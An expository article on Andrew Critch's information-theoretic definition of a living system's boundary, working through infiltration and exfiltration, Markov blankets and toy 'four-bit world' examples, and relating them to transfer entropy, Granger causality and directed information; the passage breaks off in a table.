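# Defining an Agent's Boundary by Information Flow: Infiltration and Exfiltration

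## Background: inside, outside and measures of dependence

The boundary of a living system or an agent is whatever separates its inside from the world around it. One can describe a boundary by its material, as a membrane, skin or fence. Since 2022, some researchers, most of them concerned with AI safety, have tried to define it by information flow instead. On their account, a boundary is intact when the outside affects the inside only through the system's perceptions, and the inside affects the outside only through the system's actions. They count influence by any other route as a leak.

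A bacterium in pond water has a membrane with receptors and ion channels (small gates), which respond to particular conditions outside the cell. When sugar in the water binds to a receptor, the receptor changes shape, which changes the chemistry inside. A needle pushed through the membrane also changes the chemistry inside, possibly by the same amount, but only the needle breaches the cell.

If we can state the difference between the sugar and the needle purely in terms of which information crosses the boundary and by what route, the same definition of "intact" and "breached" might work for a person, a computer network or a country. To try this, we need a way to measure information and a way to describe which things affect which.

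### Counting information

Information is measured in bits, a unit from communication engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the basic problem as reproducing at one place a message from another, and he measured messages by how unpredictable they are. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits, so heads from a fair coin yields one bit and a certain event yields none. If a biased coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads yields about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.3.

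Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything a variable X can do:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the lopsided coin about 0.47. Scarlett (2025) gives a theorem in *CS5275 Lecture 8* that the average length of a compressed record can come as close to the entropy as one likes but never fall below it. A record of 1,000 tosses of the lopsided coin therefore needs about 470 bits. Scarlett also stresses that entropy depends only on the probabilities of events, not on their importance. So anyone who knows the probabilities can count the bits that cross a membrane without first agreeing on what is good for the cell. But a bit that triggers the cell's death counts the same as a bit that makes it swim left.

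Mutual information measures how far two variables depend on each other. Imagine a clerk who watches a fair coin X and writes down the result as Y, but writes the wrong face one time in ten. Each variable alone has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair together has 1.47 bits and not 2, because someone who already knows the coin has only the clerk's errors left to learn. The overlap is the mutual information:

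I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits

*Entropy 101* (Barak, 2012) describes mutual information as the number of bits one learns about X from seeing Y. It would be 1 for a clerk who always records the coin flip correctly and 0 for a clerk who guesses. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are statistically independent. It is also symmetric, so the record provides as much information about the coin as the coin provides about the record, even though the coin determines the record and not the other way around.

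Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the number of bits that X gives about Y once a third variable Z is known. Barak computes it by fixing Z at each of its values, finding the mutual information of X and Y for that value, and averaging the results weighted by the probability of each value. Knowing Z can remove a dependence between X and Y or create one, as four arrangements of fair coins show.

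| How the coins behave | Bits shared by X and Y | Bits shared by X and Y, given Z |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate tosses | 0 | 0 |
| Y copies X; Z is a separate toss | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y both copy Z | 1 | 0 |
| X and Y are separate tosses; Z records whether they differ | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the surprising one. *Anatomy of a Bit* (James, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2011) uses it to show that independent variables need not be conditionally independent. Two separate coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows that the results differ can work out one from the other.

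Because the conditional quantity is an average, it can make a rare event look small. If a hole in a membrane opens one time in a hundred and lets one bit through each time, an observer who can see whether the hole is open will compute an average flow of 0.01 bits.

### Chains, arrows and interventions

A fair coin is tossed and then, once a minute, turned over with probability 0.1. The starting face shares 0.53 bits of information with the face one minute later and 0.32 bits with the face two minutes later. Once the face at minute one is known, the starting face doesn't help predict the face at minute two, so the mutual information between them, conditional on the face at minute one, is exactly zero. A process like this, in which the past affects the future only through the present, is a Markov chain. The starting face and the face at minute two are conditionally independent, which means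 that they are independent given a third variable, even though they depend on each other without it. The fall from 0.53 to 0.32 bits is an example of the data processing inequality, which states that in a Markov chain from X through Y to Z, Z holds no more information about X than Y does.

Probabilities alone do not show what causes what, so researchers add a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from X to Y if X directly affects Y. Most of what the diagram claims lies in its missing arrows. Leaving out the arrow from X to Y asserts that X affects Y only through other variables in the diagram, if at all. Chris Lakin builds such a diagram for a human being in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023). He draws one Markov chain for the person, one for the environment and one for the boundary between them, and joins each to its neighbour. Light from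 the environment reaches the eyes, which belong to the boundary, and the eyes pass signals to the brain. No arrow runs directly between the environment and the person. Lakin concedes that this is an idealisation, since viruses get in and brain waves radiate out, and he treats the absence of direct arrows as something that people work to approximate.

The arrows describe what would happen under intervention, which is different from what an observer would see. Go back to the clerk. An observer who finds "heads" in the record should be 90% confident that the coin shows heads. Someone who grabs the pen and writes "heads" learns nothing about the coin, which still shows heads with probability one half. The usual notation for the difference, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is

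P(X = heads | Y = heads) = 0.9, but P(X = heads | do(Y = heads)) = 0.5

where "do" marks a value that somebody has set from outside the system. Setting the coin by hand, by contrast, does change what the clerk writes. Intervention thus recovers the direction that mutual information lacks.

The distinction matters for boundaries because inside and outside can be statistically dependent even when nothing crosses between them. When a bacterium divides, both daughters inherit copies of the same genes. A biologist who sequences one daughter learns a lot about the inside of the other, even if the other's membrane is intact. If the biologist then edits a gene in the first daughter, the second does not change.

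### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. In symbols, I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0. The coin on the table gives an example if its three faces stand for pond, membrane and interior. The membrane registers the state of the pond with a 10% error, and the interior registers the state of the membrane with a further 10% error. Pond and interior share 0.32 bits, but they share none given the membrane, so the membrane is a blanket.

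Suppose the membrane now has a hole, so that water flows in and the interior matches the pond exactly, while the receptors still register the pond with 10% error. The pond and interior then share a full bit of information, and 0.47 bits of it remain once the membrane's state is known. They would also share a full bit if the membrane were unbroken and its receptors flawless, but the remainder would be zero. We can't tell a punctured cell from a healthy one with accurate receptors by the total information that gets in, so the useful measure is the part that the membrane's state doesn't account for.

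The definition requires care about what goes into the blanket. Suppose a channel opens only when conditions inside and outside differ, and the two conditions are otherwise unrelated. An observer who knows whether the channel is open can then infer one side from the other, so the remainder is a full bit although nothing has crossed (bottom row of the table). Some authors identify the blanket from the arrows of a causal diagram, while one commenter on Lakin's post prefers the more general definition by statistical independence, which does not tie the blanket to fixed points in a diagram.

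Neither the definition of a blanket nor conditional mutual information changes when inside and outside are swapped. If we reverse the pond example, the interior varies on its own, the membrane copies it with a 10% error, and the pond picks up the membrane's secretions with another 10% error. The cell only received information before and now only sends it, but the interior and the pond still share 0.32 bits, and none given the membrane. Being controlled from outside and being spied on from outside are different problems, however, and computer security has long treated them separately, as matters of integrity and confidentiality.

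The researcher Andrew Critch gave the flow definition its mathematical form in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). In a comment on that post, Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, writes that he had been thinking of the boundary as symmetric. He knew this was a mistake, but he learned from the post how important a mistake it was. Critch's remedy is to split the boundary into a part that carries perceptions inward and a part that carries actions outward.

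### Where the proposal came from

Critch came to the subject from bargaining theory, not biology. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, July 2022) starts from a gap in the standard models of negotiation. The best-known solutions, such as John Nash's, predict a deal from what each party would get if the talks failed, and they treat this fallback as fixed, though in practice it often isn't. If a businessman threatens his counterpart during a negotiation, the counterpart may go to the police instead of going home, so what happens in the talks changes what each of them gets outside. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. Critch argues that a fallback stays fixed only where something protects it, which for most people is a home with a door. Cell membranes, firewalls and national borders play a similar role. He also argues that utility theory, which describes agents by their preferences, had no concept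 for such things.

If a boundary is meant to settle where bargaining between preferences begins, its definition should not depend on what the parties want. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which followed in October, builds such a definition from Shannon's mutual information and Pearl's causal diagrams. Critch expects that very different agents could agree on it, because anyone can in principle measure whether information crosses the boundary. He also conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop norms of respect for one another's boundaries, but he labels this as speculation and offers no proof.

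The contrast with preferences is weaker than it first appears. Some preferences can be inspected, such as those a programmer writes into source code, and a count of bits is objective only after someone has decided which variables belong to the inside, the boundary and the outside. Critch's approach can still describe the boundary of a bacterium or a country without first settling what the bacterium or country wants.

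The idea of a boundary was also already familiar to students of living systems. In a comment on the July post, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the field of autopoiesis, which studies how organisms produce and maintain themselves, had understood its importance for years. Critch agreed but replied that his complaint was about economics and game theory. After finishing a second draft of his definition, he also found a nearly identical division of the world in a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. He disagrees with their assumption that an organism acts to minimise surprise, because he thinks many organisms settle for outcomes that are good enough and persist because they keep their own decision-making going.

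Later interest has come mostly from people who want a safety rule for powerful AI systems. In a January 2023 statement, collected in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as "davidad", names defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings as his favourite goal for such a system. He considered it far less ambitious than teaching a machine human values. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Dalrymple and Lakin, 2024), a published dialogue, describes the aim more exactly as formalising prohibitions on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy and, at the most ambitious, on excluding them from cooperation. Dalrymple accepts there that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that goods such as clean air and water would probably need rules of their own. He credits the mathematics of boundaries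 to Critch, but says he does not yet see how to work out the mathematics of Critch's larger idea, a "boundary protocol" under which one party may properly open its boundary to another.

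## Critch's definition: a directed Markov blanket that may leak

Critch defines a living system as (a) a part of the world with (b) a boundary that approximately causally separates its interior from the rest of the world. The boundary (c) divides into features that direct influence outward and features that direct it inward, and the boundary and interior together (d) make decisions that maintain all four properties. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he gives each property a mathematical form. He calls a boundary with properties (b) and (c) an "approximate directed Markov blanket", and infiltration and exfiltration measure how far it falls short of a perfect one.

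### The world as a chain of full states

Critch treats the whole world as a Markov chain. At each time step the world is in some state W, and a transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state. T and the probabilities of the starting states determine the probability of every possible history of the world. Critch writes φ for this distribution over histories. He knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and thinks the concept of a boundary still works without them.

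W is the complete state of the world, not the simplified picture an organism might have of itself and its surroundings, which Critch leaves to later work. This keeps the definition clean, but nobody can write down W for a real organism, so any practical measurement has to use a coarser description.

He then factors W into the viscera V (the state of the inside), the environment E and the boundary, which he factors into an active part A and a passive part P. The viscera mainly control A, which can be read as the system's actions. The environment mainly controls P, which can be read as its perceptions. When a person reads a letter, P includes the pattern of light on the retina, A includes the tension in the muscles that hold the page, V includes the state of the brain, and E includes the letter. The values of V, A, P and E must together determine W, with nothing counted twice. These parts are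 sets of features and need not occupy separate regions of space. The word "mainly" allows a feature of the boundary to respond to both sides. Critch and Garrabrant disagree about how realistic a clean split into A and P is.

### Four missing arrows

Each of the four variables could directly affect all four at the next time step, which makes sixteen possible arrows. Critch's causal diagram leaves out four of them.

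| Next state of | May depend directly on | Missing arrow from |
|---|---|---|
| V (viscera) | V, A, P | E |
| A (active boundary) | V, A, P | E |
| P (passive boundary) | A, P, E | V |
| E (environment) | A, P, E | V |

The needle through the cell membrane creates an arrow from E to V. Grabbing a person's hand and moving it creates an arrow from E to A. A scanner that reads a person's unexpressed thoughts creates an arrow from V to E. The arrow from V to P would mean that the inside sets its own perceptions directly, as if the brain could change what the retina registers without moving the eyes.

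The blanket gets its direction from the rows for A and P. Both the inside and the outside may respond to the whole boundary, but only the inside may act directly on A, and only the outside may act directly on P. The diagram also allows an arrow from P to A, so a reflex can run from perception to action without passing through the viscera.

These arrows also impose a delay. Information from the environment needs at least two steps to reach the viscera, one to P and one from P to V. A commenter on Critch's post notes that when two such systems are in conversation, with each one's actions feeding the other's perceptions, neither can get a reply within one step. The quickest exchange takes three steps, from the first system's action to the second's perception, to the second's action, and back to the first's perception. The commenter also points out that one can write Critch's leak formulas in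 the usual notation for artificial agents, with the agent's internal state for V, its observation for P and its action for A.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch expects all four missing arrows to be faintly present in any real system, so he measures how much they carry. With a prime for the next time step, the leak at a single step is

infiltration = I((V′,A′); E | V,A,P)

exfiltration = I((P′,E′); V | A,P,E)

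Infiltration is the number of bits that the present environment provides about the system's next internal state (its viscera) and next actions, given its present viscera, actions and perceptions. It therefore excludes any information that the present perceptions already provide. Exfiltration is the number of bits that the present viscera provide about the next perceptions and next environment, given the present actions, perceptions and environment. Critch says a perfect information boundary exists when both are zero at every step.

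The full definitions combine these one-step quantities over time with an aggregation function, which Critch leaves open. He suggests a plain average, a discounted average (which gives later steps less weight) or the maximum. Suppose infiltration is one bit at a single step and zero at the other 999. The maximum is 1 bit and the plain average is 0.001 bits. A discounted average whose weights shrink by 1% per step is 0.01 bits if the breach comes at the first step and about 0.00007 bits if it comes 500 steps later. The choice of function matters a great deal for any safety rule built on these numbers, because a breach that kills a cell could get any of these values.

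### The four-bit world

The smallest world with all the necessary parts has one binary variable each for V, A, P and E. At every step:

- E is a fresh toss of a fair coin.
- P′ = E, so the next perception copies the present environment.
- A′ = V, so the next action copies the present viscera.
- V′ = P with probability 1 − e, and otherwise V′ = E.

The number e measures how much the boundary leaks. At e = 0, information about the environment reaches the viscera only through perception, and at e = 1, the viscera copy the environment directly.

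To find the infiltration, start with someone who knows V, A and P. This person can predict A′ exactly. V′ differs from P only if the leak happens and E also differs from P, which has probability e/2. The person's uncertainty about V′ is therefore H(e/2), where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Now tell the person E as well. Half the time E equals P, and V′ is certain. The other half, V′ differs from P with probability e, which leaves an uncertainty of H(e). The average is H(e)/2, and the drop in uncertainty is the infiltration:

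infiltration = H(e/2) − H(e)/2

| Leak probability e | Infiltration in bits per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 |

For small leaks the infiltration is close to e/2 bits. Exfiltration is zero for every e, because P′ copies E and the next environment is a fresh coin, so neither depends on V. (Nothing in this world responds to A either, so the system acts without effect.)

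Even at e = 1, the viscera receive no information that they wouldn't receive with the hole closed, since each coin would still reach V through P one step later. The one bit of infiltration measures only the bit's route, and perhaps how early it arrived.

The result depends heavily on the length of a time step. If we record the intact world (e = 0) only at every second step, the coin moves from E to P to V between recordings. V then equals the environment at the previous recording, which could not have been predicted from the earlier V, A and P alone. Infiltration is therefore one bit, the same as for the wide-open hole, although the boundary hasn't changed. Critch remarks that future work could add a parameter for the resolution of time, but he doesn't think it crucial. The four-bit world suggests that it is, because ordinary perception counts as a leak if the step is longer than a signal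 takes to pass through perception.

The two formulas also miss one kind of dependence that the causal diagram forbids. Suppose a single fresh coin flip sets both V′ and E′ at each step, so that inside and outside are always identical. Infiltration is zero because anyone who knows V already knows E, and exfiltration is zero because anyone who knows E already knows V. The diagram excludes this world because it requires V′ and E′ to be independent given the whole present state, which zero infiltration and zero exfiltration do not by themselves guarantee.

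### Decision rules and description error

Property (d) concerns decisions. The true transition function gives the probabilities of V′ and A′ from all four variables. Critch defines a decision rule, r, as any function that gives probabilities for V′ and A′ from V, A and P alone. Describing a system by such a rule means assuming that the environment affects its decisions only through its perceptions. Similarly, a situation rule describes the outside by giving probabilities for P′ and E′ from A, P and E alone. A situation rule can be exactly right only if exfiltration is zero.

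Description error measures how badly a decision rule predicts what the system does, regardless of how well the system decides. A moth that always flies into the lamp may have a decision rule with almost no description error. Critch allows any measure that is zero exactly when the rule agrees with the true transition function. So if a rule that doesn't use E predicts V′ and A′ perfectly at every step, then E gives no further information about them, and infiltration is zero.

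One of the two measures he suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution T and a predicted one r, it is

D(T‖r) = Σ T(y) log₂(T(y)/r(y))

and it says how many bits more surprised, on average, someone who relies on r will be than someone who knows T. With this measure one can say much more than the corollary does: the smallest average error that any decision rule can achieve is exactly the one-step infiltration.

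To see why, write Z for the triple (V,A,P) and Y for the pair (V′,A′). Even when Z has a definite value z, the true distribution of Y still varies with the environment, so call it T(y|z,E). Average it over all the environments that occur together with z, weighted by how often they do. The result is a single blended distribution, M(y|z), which no longer refers to E and is therefore itself a decision rule. For any other rule r, a logarithm splits in two:

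log₂(T(y|z,E)/r(y|z)) = log₂(T(y|z,E)/M(y|z)) + log₂(M(y|z)/r(y|z))

Now average each term over everything that can happen at that step. The left side becomes the average KL error of r. The first term on the right becomes I(Y;E|Z), which is the infiltration. The second becomes the average KL divergence between M and r, which is never negative and is zero when r equals M. So

error of r = infiltration + distance of r from the best rule

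Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the version without Z the golden formula and draw the same conclusion, that mutual information is the smallest average divergence from a single fixed guess. Yang, Hamidi and colleagues (2023) apply the version with Z to programs that sort images into classes, in *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification*. Such a program gives somewhat different probabilities for different images of the same class, and the average KL divergence of these outputs from their mean is a conditional mutual information. In Critch's setting, environments take the place of images, and infiltration is the scatter of the system's behaviour around M as the environment varies.

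In the four-bit world, the best decision rule makes A′ equal to V with certainty and V′ equal to P with probability 1 − e/2, which is 95% at e = 0.1. When the environment agrees with P, the true probability that V′ equals P is 100%, and the rule's error is 0.074 bits. When the environment disagrees, the true probability is 90%, and the error is 0.030 bits. The average, 0.052 bits, is the infiltration in the table above. A rule that uses 90% in both cases ignores the fact that a leak often delivers the same value as perception, and its average error is 0.076 bits. The extra 0.024 bits come from the rule's inaccuracy, not from the leak.

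A small KL error therefore proves that the leak is small, but a large error may come from a bad rule rather than a large leak.

Critch's other suggestion is the average Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It requires a distance between states. If the two values of a bit are one unit apart, the 95% rule, the 90% rule and the rule that V′ always copies P all have a Wasserstein error of 0.05. The always-copy rule has an infinite KL error because it gives zero probability to something that sometimes happens. Both measures satisfy Critch's requirement and support his corollary, but only the KL error has infiltration as its minimum.

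### Rules that keep themselves true

A decision rule must also stay accurate over time. Critch considers a family of rules parameterised by θ, which might be the weights of a neural network. For example, a rule might update beliefs based on P, store the result in V′, and choose at random among actions that nearly maximise some utility function. Critch calls a rule a good fit for a stretch of time if its description error, aggregated over that stretch, is small.

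A good fit implies that infiltration during the stretch wasn't large, so the boundary stayed fairly intact. It also implies that the system's own choices didn't badly damage the rule's accuracy, either at once or later. Suppose a cell in a pond full of sugar takes in water whenever its receptors detect sugar. A rule to that effect describes the cell well until it bursts. After that, the pond directly sets the chemistry inside, and no decision rule predicts it well. If the stretch continues long enough past the burst, the rule isn't a good fit, so the cell fails the condition even though its receptors worked and nobody attacked it.

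The definition is deliberately circular, since the rule has to produce behaviour that keeps the rule true. Critch justifies this by selection, because systems that decide in ways that perpetuate themselves last longer, so there are more of them. The situation rule has a matching condition, that the environment must not make the rule inaccurate. Critch reads this condition as defining a niche, meaning surroundings that are hospitable enough, and holds that an organism needs both conditions to survive.

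A good fit limits infiltration over the whole stretch only if the two aggregation functions match. If one averages the description error but takes the maximum of the infiltration, a total breach at one step in a thousand can produce an average error of 0.001 and a maximum infiltration of one bit. Critch therefore asks for functions where a limit on one gives a limit on the other, such as two averages or two maxima.

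A system that can't break satisfies property (d) easily. In the four-bit world at e = 0, the rule "V′ = P and A′ = V" has zero description error forever, because the laws of that world never change. Four bits that copy one another therefore pass the formal test for a living system. The test is informative only when a system's choices could end its own pattern of choosing, as with the cell in the sugary pond.

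### Lakin's restatement, active inference and Cartesian frames

In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin drops most of this apparatus and defines a boundary violation simply as infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. He treats exfiltration, which people also try to prevent, as a matter of privacy rather than a violation. Lakin's definition is stricter than Critch's in one respect, because Critch doesn't count a crossing as a violation if it accords with the organism's own decision rule, as when two paramecia open up to exchange DNA.

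Lakin's definition is looser in another respect. He draws the boundary as a single variable, so the environment may act on any part of it. He didn't think splitting it into A and P was necessary for his purpose, though he says a more thorough version would do so. Suppose that in a four-bit world the viscera still copy P, but the environment sets the actions directly, so that A′ = E. This is like someone grabbing and moving a person's hand while leaving their mind intact. Infiltration by Critch's formula is one bit, because the formula includes A′. Lakin's diagram shows no violation, because no arrow runs from the environment to the person's inside.

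Friston divides the world in a similar way in active inference, his theory that organisms perceive and act to keep surprise low. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) describes the blanket in that theory as a set of sensory and active states, where internal states can affect external ones only through the active states. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026), a test of the theory on simulated chemical spots that divide, lists three requirements that it attributes to Friston. The blanket must change slowly compared with the states it couples, it must have distinct sensory and active directions, and internal and external states must be independent given the blanket. Critch doesn't require the blanket to change slowly, and his independence condition concerns the next time step.

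In the four-bit world, the environment's present coin is fresh, so it is independent of the present viscera however large the hole is. The information that V and E share given A and P at the same moment is therefore zero even at e = 1, when the viscera copy the environment directly. But infiltration is measured between the present environment and the next state of the viscera, so at e = 1 it is one bit.

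Critch's decision rule can be any function of V, A and P, so his definition doesn't need the assumption about surprise that he rejects. Active inference uses free energy as a stand-in for surprise and assumes that organisms minimise it. Critch also objects that this assumption overlooks organisms' ability to strike bargains that save energy and then spend the savings on their own aims. He concludes that active inference isn't quite the right basis for respect for boundaries as a moral principle.

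A closer relative in decision theory is Garrabrant's Cartesian frame, which represents an agent and its environment as a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each cell is the resulting world. Critch describes his own formalism as much like a frame extended over time, with the agent further divided into boundary and viscera. He avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic. A single frame has no next step, so one-step leakage cannot be measured in it. Garrabrant would like to reserve "frame" for ways of factoring the world into features and "boundary" for ways of dividing physical space, and Critch agrees with the distinction. By that usage, Critch's formal definition is closer to a frame than his examples of membranes and fences suggest, because V, A, P and E are features and need not be places.

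## Transfer entropy and directed information

Critch wrote his leak formulas for living systems, but physicists, economists and communication engineers had already spent decades measuring how one signal influences another. Infiltration is a special case of their transfer entropy and is closely related to their directed information. Results about both measures also apply to boundaries, including one showing that infiltration can count the same fact about the environment again at every step.

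### Transfer entropy

Two signals can share information because one drives the other, because both respond to something else, or because they started out alike. Mutual information can't separate these cases, even if one signal is compared with a delayed copy of the other. In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed comparing two forecasts of a signal Y. The first uses only Y's own recent past, and the second also uses the recent past of X. Transfer entropy is the average number of bits by which the second forecast reduces the uncertainty:

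T(X→Y) = I(Y at t+1 ; last l values of X | last k values of Y)

The analyst chooses the history lengths k and l, and Schreiber notes that l = 1 is usually preferable for ease of computation. The name "transfer entropy" is misleading, since the quantity is a conditional mutual information and "not an entropy proper", as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) puts it.

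Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated row of sites, each driven by its neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring sites then shared one bit of mutual information, although no information was passing between them any more, and the transfer entropy was zero.

To get infiltration, let the source be the environment E and the target the pair (V,A), which we can call S for "system". Set both history lengths to one. Schreiber also allows for a known third influence, which one adds to what both forecasts may use, and the passive boundary P goes there:

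infiltration = I(S at t+1 ; E at t | S at t, P at t)

Infiltration is the transfer entropy from E to S given P, with history lengths k = l = 1. Exfiltration is the transfer entropy from V to (P,E) given A.

Conditioning on P distinguishes a leak from perception. In the intact four-bit world, each environmental coin reaches the viscera through P two steps later. With l = 2, transfer entropy from E to S is therefore one bit per step without conditioning on P, even though the boundary has no hole, and zero with it. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives the same error for signals that spread through branching networks, where transfer entropy without appropriate conditioning gives many false links. So P must include all of the agent's perceptions. If an analyst includes what a person sees but omits what they hear, every conversation counts as infiltration.

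Transfer entropy can also be computed for a single step, which helps with rare breaches that are hard to see in an average. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) calls this local transfer entropy. In the four-bit world with a leak probability of 0.1, the viscera differ from P at one step in twenty, and knowing E doubles the probability of that outcome, from 5% to 10%, so the local value at that step is 1 bit. At the other steps it is either 0.07 or −0.08 bits, and the average over all steps is the 0.052 bits of infiltration found earlier.

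These quantities measure only prediction. In Schreiber's last example, a recording of the breath rate and heart rate of a sleeping patient with apnea, transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath than from breath to heart. He notes that both signals could be responding to an unrecorded common trigger. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy doesn't measure flow at all, because it attributes to a source influences that cannot be localised there.

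### Granger causality

The idea of comparing forecasts is older than Schreiber's paper. The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested it in 1956, and the economist Clive Granger turned it into a test in the 1960s. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past and any other recorded variables allow. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, stress that the result depends on which variables are measured, so adding a variable can overturn it.

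In practice, Granger's test usually means fitting two linear regressions, one without X and one with it, and taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of their error variances. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that for variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution this number is exactly twice the transfer entropy. Their proof allows a conditioning variable, so P can take that place. If V, A, P and E were jointly Gaussian, one could find the infiltration by predicting the system's next state from V, A and P, and then again with E added:

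infiltration in bits = ½ log₂(error variance without E / error variance with E)

If adding E halves the error variance, the infiltration is half a bit. If the system's state has several components, the determinant of the error covariance matrix replaces the variance. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) still uses this one-step formula.

Granger causality and transfer entropy can differ when the variables aren't Gaussian. Barnett and colleagues note that a nonzero Granger causality implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but the reverse doesn't hold when the dependence isn't linear. A regression that finds no improvement from E therefore doesn't prove that a boundary is intact. They also say that only perturbing a system and observing the effects can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure.

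### Directed information and the conservation law

Communication engineers came to the problem through feedback. If a sender can see what the receiver got and adjusts the next message accordingly, the mutual information between the two records includes influence that ran backwards, from receiver to sender. Hans Marko, a German professor of communications, worked out separate measures for the two directions in the 1960s and 1970s, and applied them to the social behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey built on this in 1990 and defined directed information. For two records of n steps it is

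I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹)

where the sum runs over the steps i = 1 to n, Yᵢ is the value at step i, and Yⁱ⁻¹ is the whole record up to the step before. Directed information differs from transfer entropy in three ways. It adds up over time, its histories grow without limit, and it includes what the present value of X gives about the present value of Y. For a process whose statistics don't change over time, Amblard and Michel show that the directed information per step is the transfer entropy with unlimited history plus a term for this simultaneous dependence.

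A third process needs some care. Conditioning on the complete record of Z would include values of Z that come later than the Y being predicted. Gerhard Kramer's causal conditioning therefore uses only what Z has shown so far:

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ‖Zⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹, Zⁱ)

Even the phrase "so far" matters for boundaries. The table gives the directed information from the environment to the viscera over 1,000 steps of the four-bit world, first with no hole (e = 0) and then with a hole that is always open (e = 1).

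| Directed information from E to V | Intact boundary | Open hole |
|---|---|---|
| With no conditioning | 998 bits | 999 bits |
| Causally conditioned on P up to the previous step | 0 | 999 bits |
| Causally conditioned on P up to the present step | 0 | 0 |

Without P, the intact and the punctured cell differ by one bit, because the coins arrive one step later through perception. The last row follows Kramer's definition exactly and does not detect the hole. A coin that has just come through the hole also appears in P at the same moment, so conditioning on P removes its whole contribution, even though the coin did not come through P. Amblard and Michel conclude more generally that a conditional transfer entropy must condition only on the third process's past. Critch's formula does this, since it uses the present P to predict the next V and A.

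Directed information also obeys a conservation law, which Massey and Massey (2005), in *Conservation of mutual and directed information*, made the subject of a short paper:

I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Xⁿ)

The total information that two records share splits exactly into a forward part and a backward part. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Directed Information* with a series of fair coin tosses X and a second series Y that shows each toss one step before X does. Over n steps the two series share n − 1 bits, all of them in the backward part, from Y to X, because Y shows each toss first. The split would be the same whether Y caused the tosses or both series copied a hidden third one.

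The backward part also has a causal meaning if nothing hidden influences either series. Tsur and colleagues report a result by Maxim Raginsky that it equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of Y predicted from observing X and the distribution that would result from setting X by intervention. Without feedback from Y to X, the two distributions are the same and the divergence is zero.

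Amblard and Michel split the total into three parts by separating out the simultaneous dependence. Applied to the viscera and the environment, and conditioned on the past of the boundary, the three parts are:

- the influence of the environment's past on V, which is infiltration into the viscera with whole histories in place of single steps;
- the influence of the viscera's past on E, which is exfiltration into the environment in the same sense;
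- the dependence between V and E at the same moment, given everything before it.

Critch's formulas have no counterpart to the third part, so they miss one bit each time in the world where a fresh coin flip sets both V and E at each step.

### Infiltration compared with whole histories

Infiltration uses one step of history and directed information uses all of it. To compare them, write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once Y is known. At a single step,

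infiltration = H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ,Pₜ) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ,Pₜ,Eₜ)

whole-history version = H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sᵗ,Pᵗ) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sᵗ,Pᵗ,Eᵗ)

The last terms of the two lines are equal. S, P and E together are the complete state of the world, and in a Markov chain the past adds nothing once the complete present state is known. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore leaves

gap = H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ,Pₜ) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sᵗ,Pᵗ) = I(Sₜ₊₁ ; Sᵗ⁻¹,Pᵗ⁻¹ | Sₜ,Pₜ)

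Infiltration is never smaller than the whole-history version, because the gap between them is a conditional mutual information, which is never negative. The gap is the number of bits the system's own past, including its past perceptions, would have provided about its next state. Tsur and colleagues give a bound of the same form for directed information in general. Shortened histories can overstate the true rate because the receiving process need not be Markov, even if the joint process is.

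The gap can become large in a punctured cell. In this version of the four-bit world, the pond is either acid or alkaline, settled by one coin toss at the start and never changed. The receptors detect nothing, so P is a fresh coin toss at each step, unrelated to the pond. Through a hole, the pond sets V directly at every step, with a 10% chance of error, and A copies the previous V as before. V and A together hold the last two readings of the pond. These leave some doubt about whether the pond is acid, so E still helps to predict the next reading, and infiltration stays at 0.120 bits per step indefinitely.

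An observer with the whole record does better as the readings accumulate.

| Readings recorded so far | Infiltration | Whole-history version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.120 bits | 0.120 bits |
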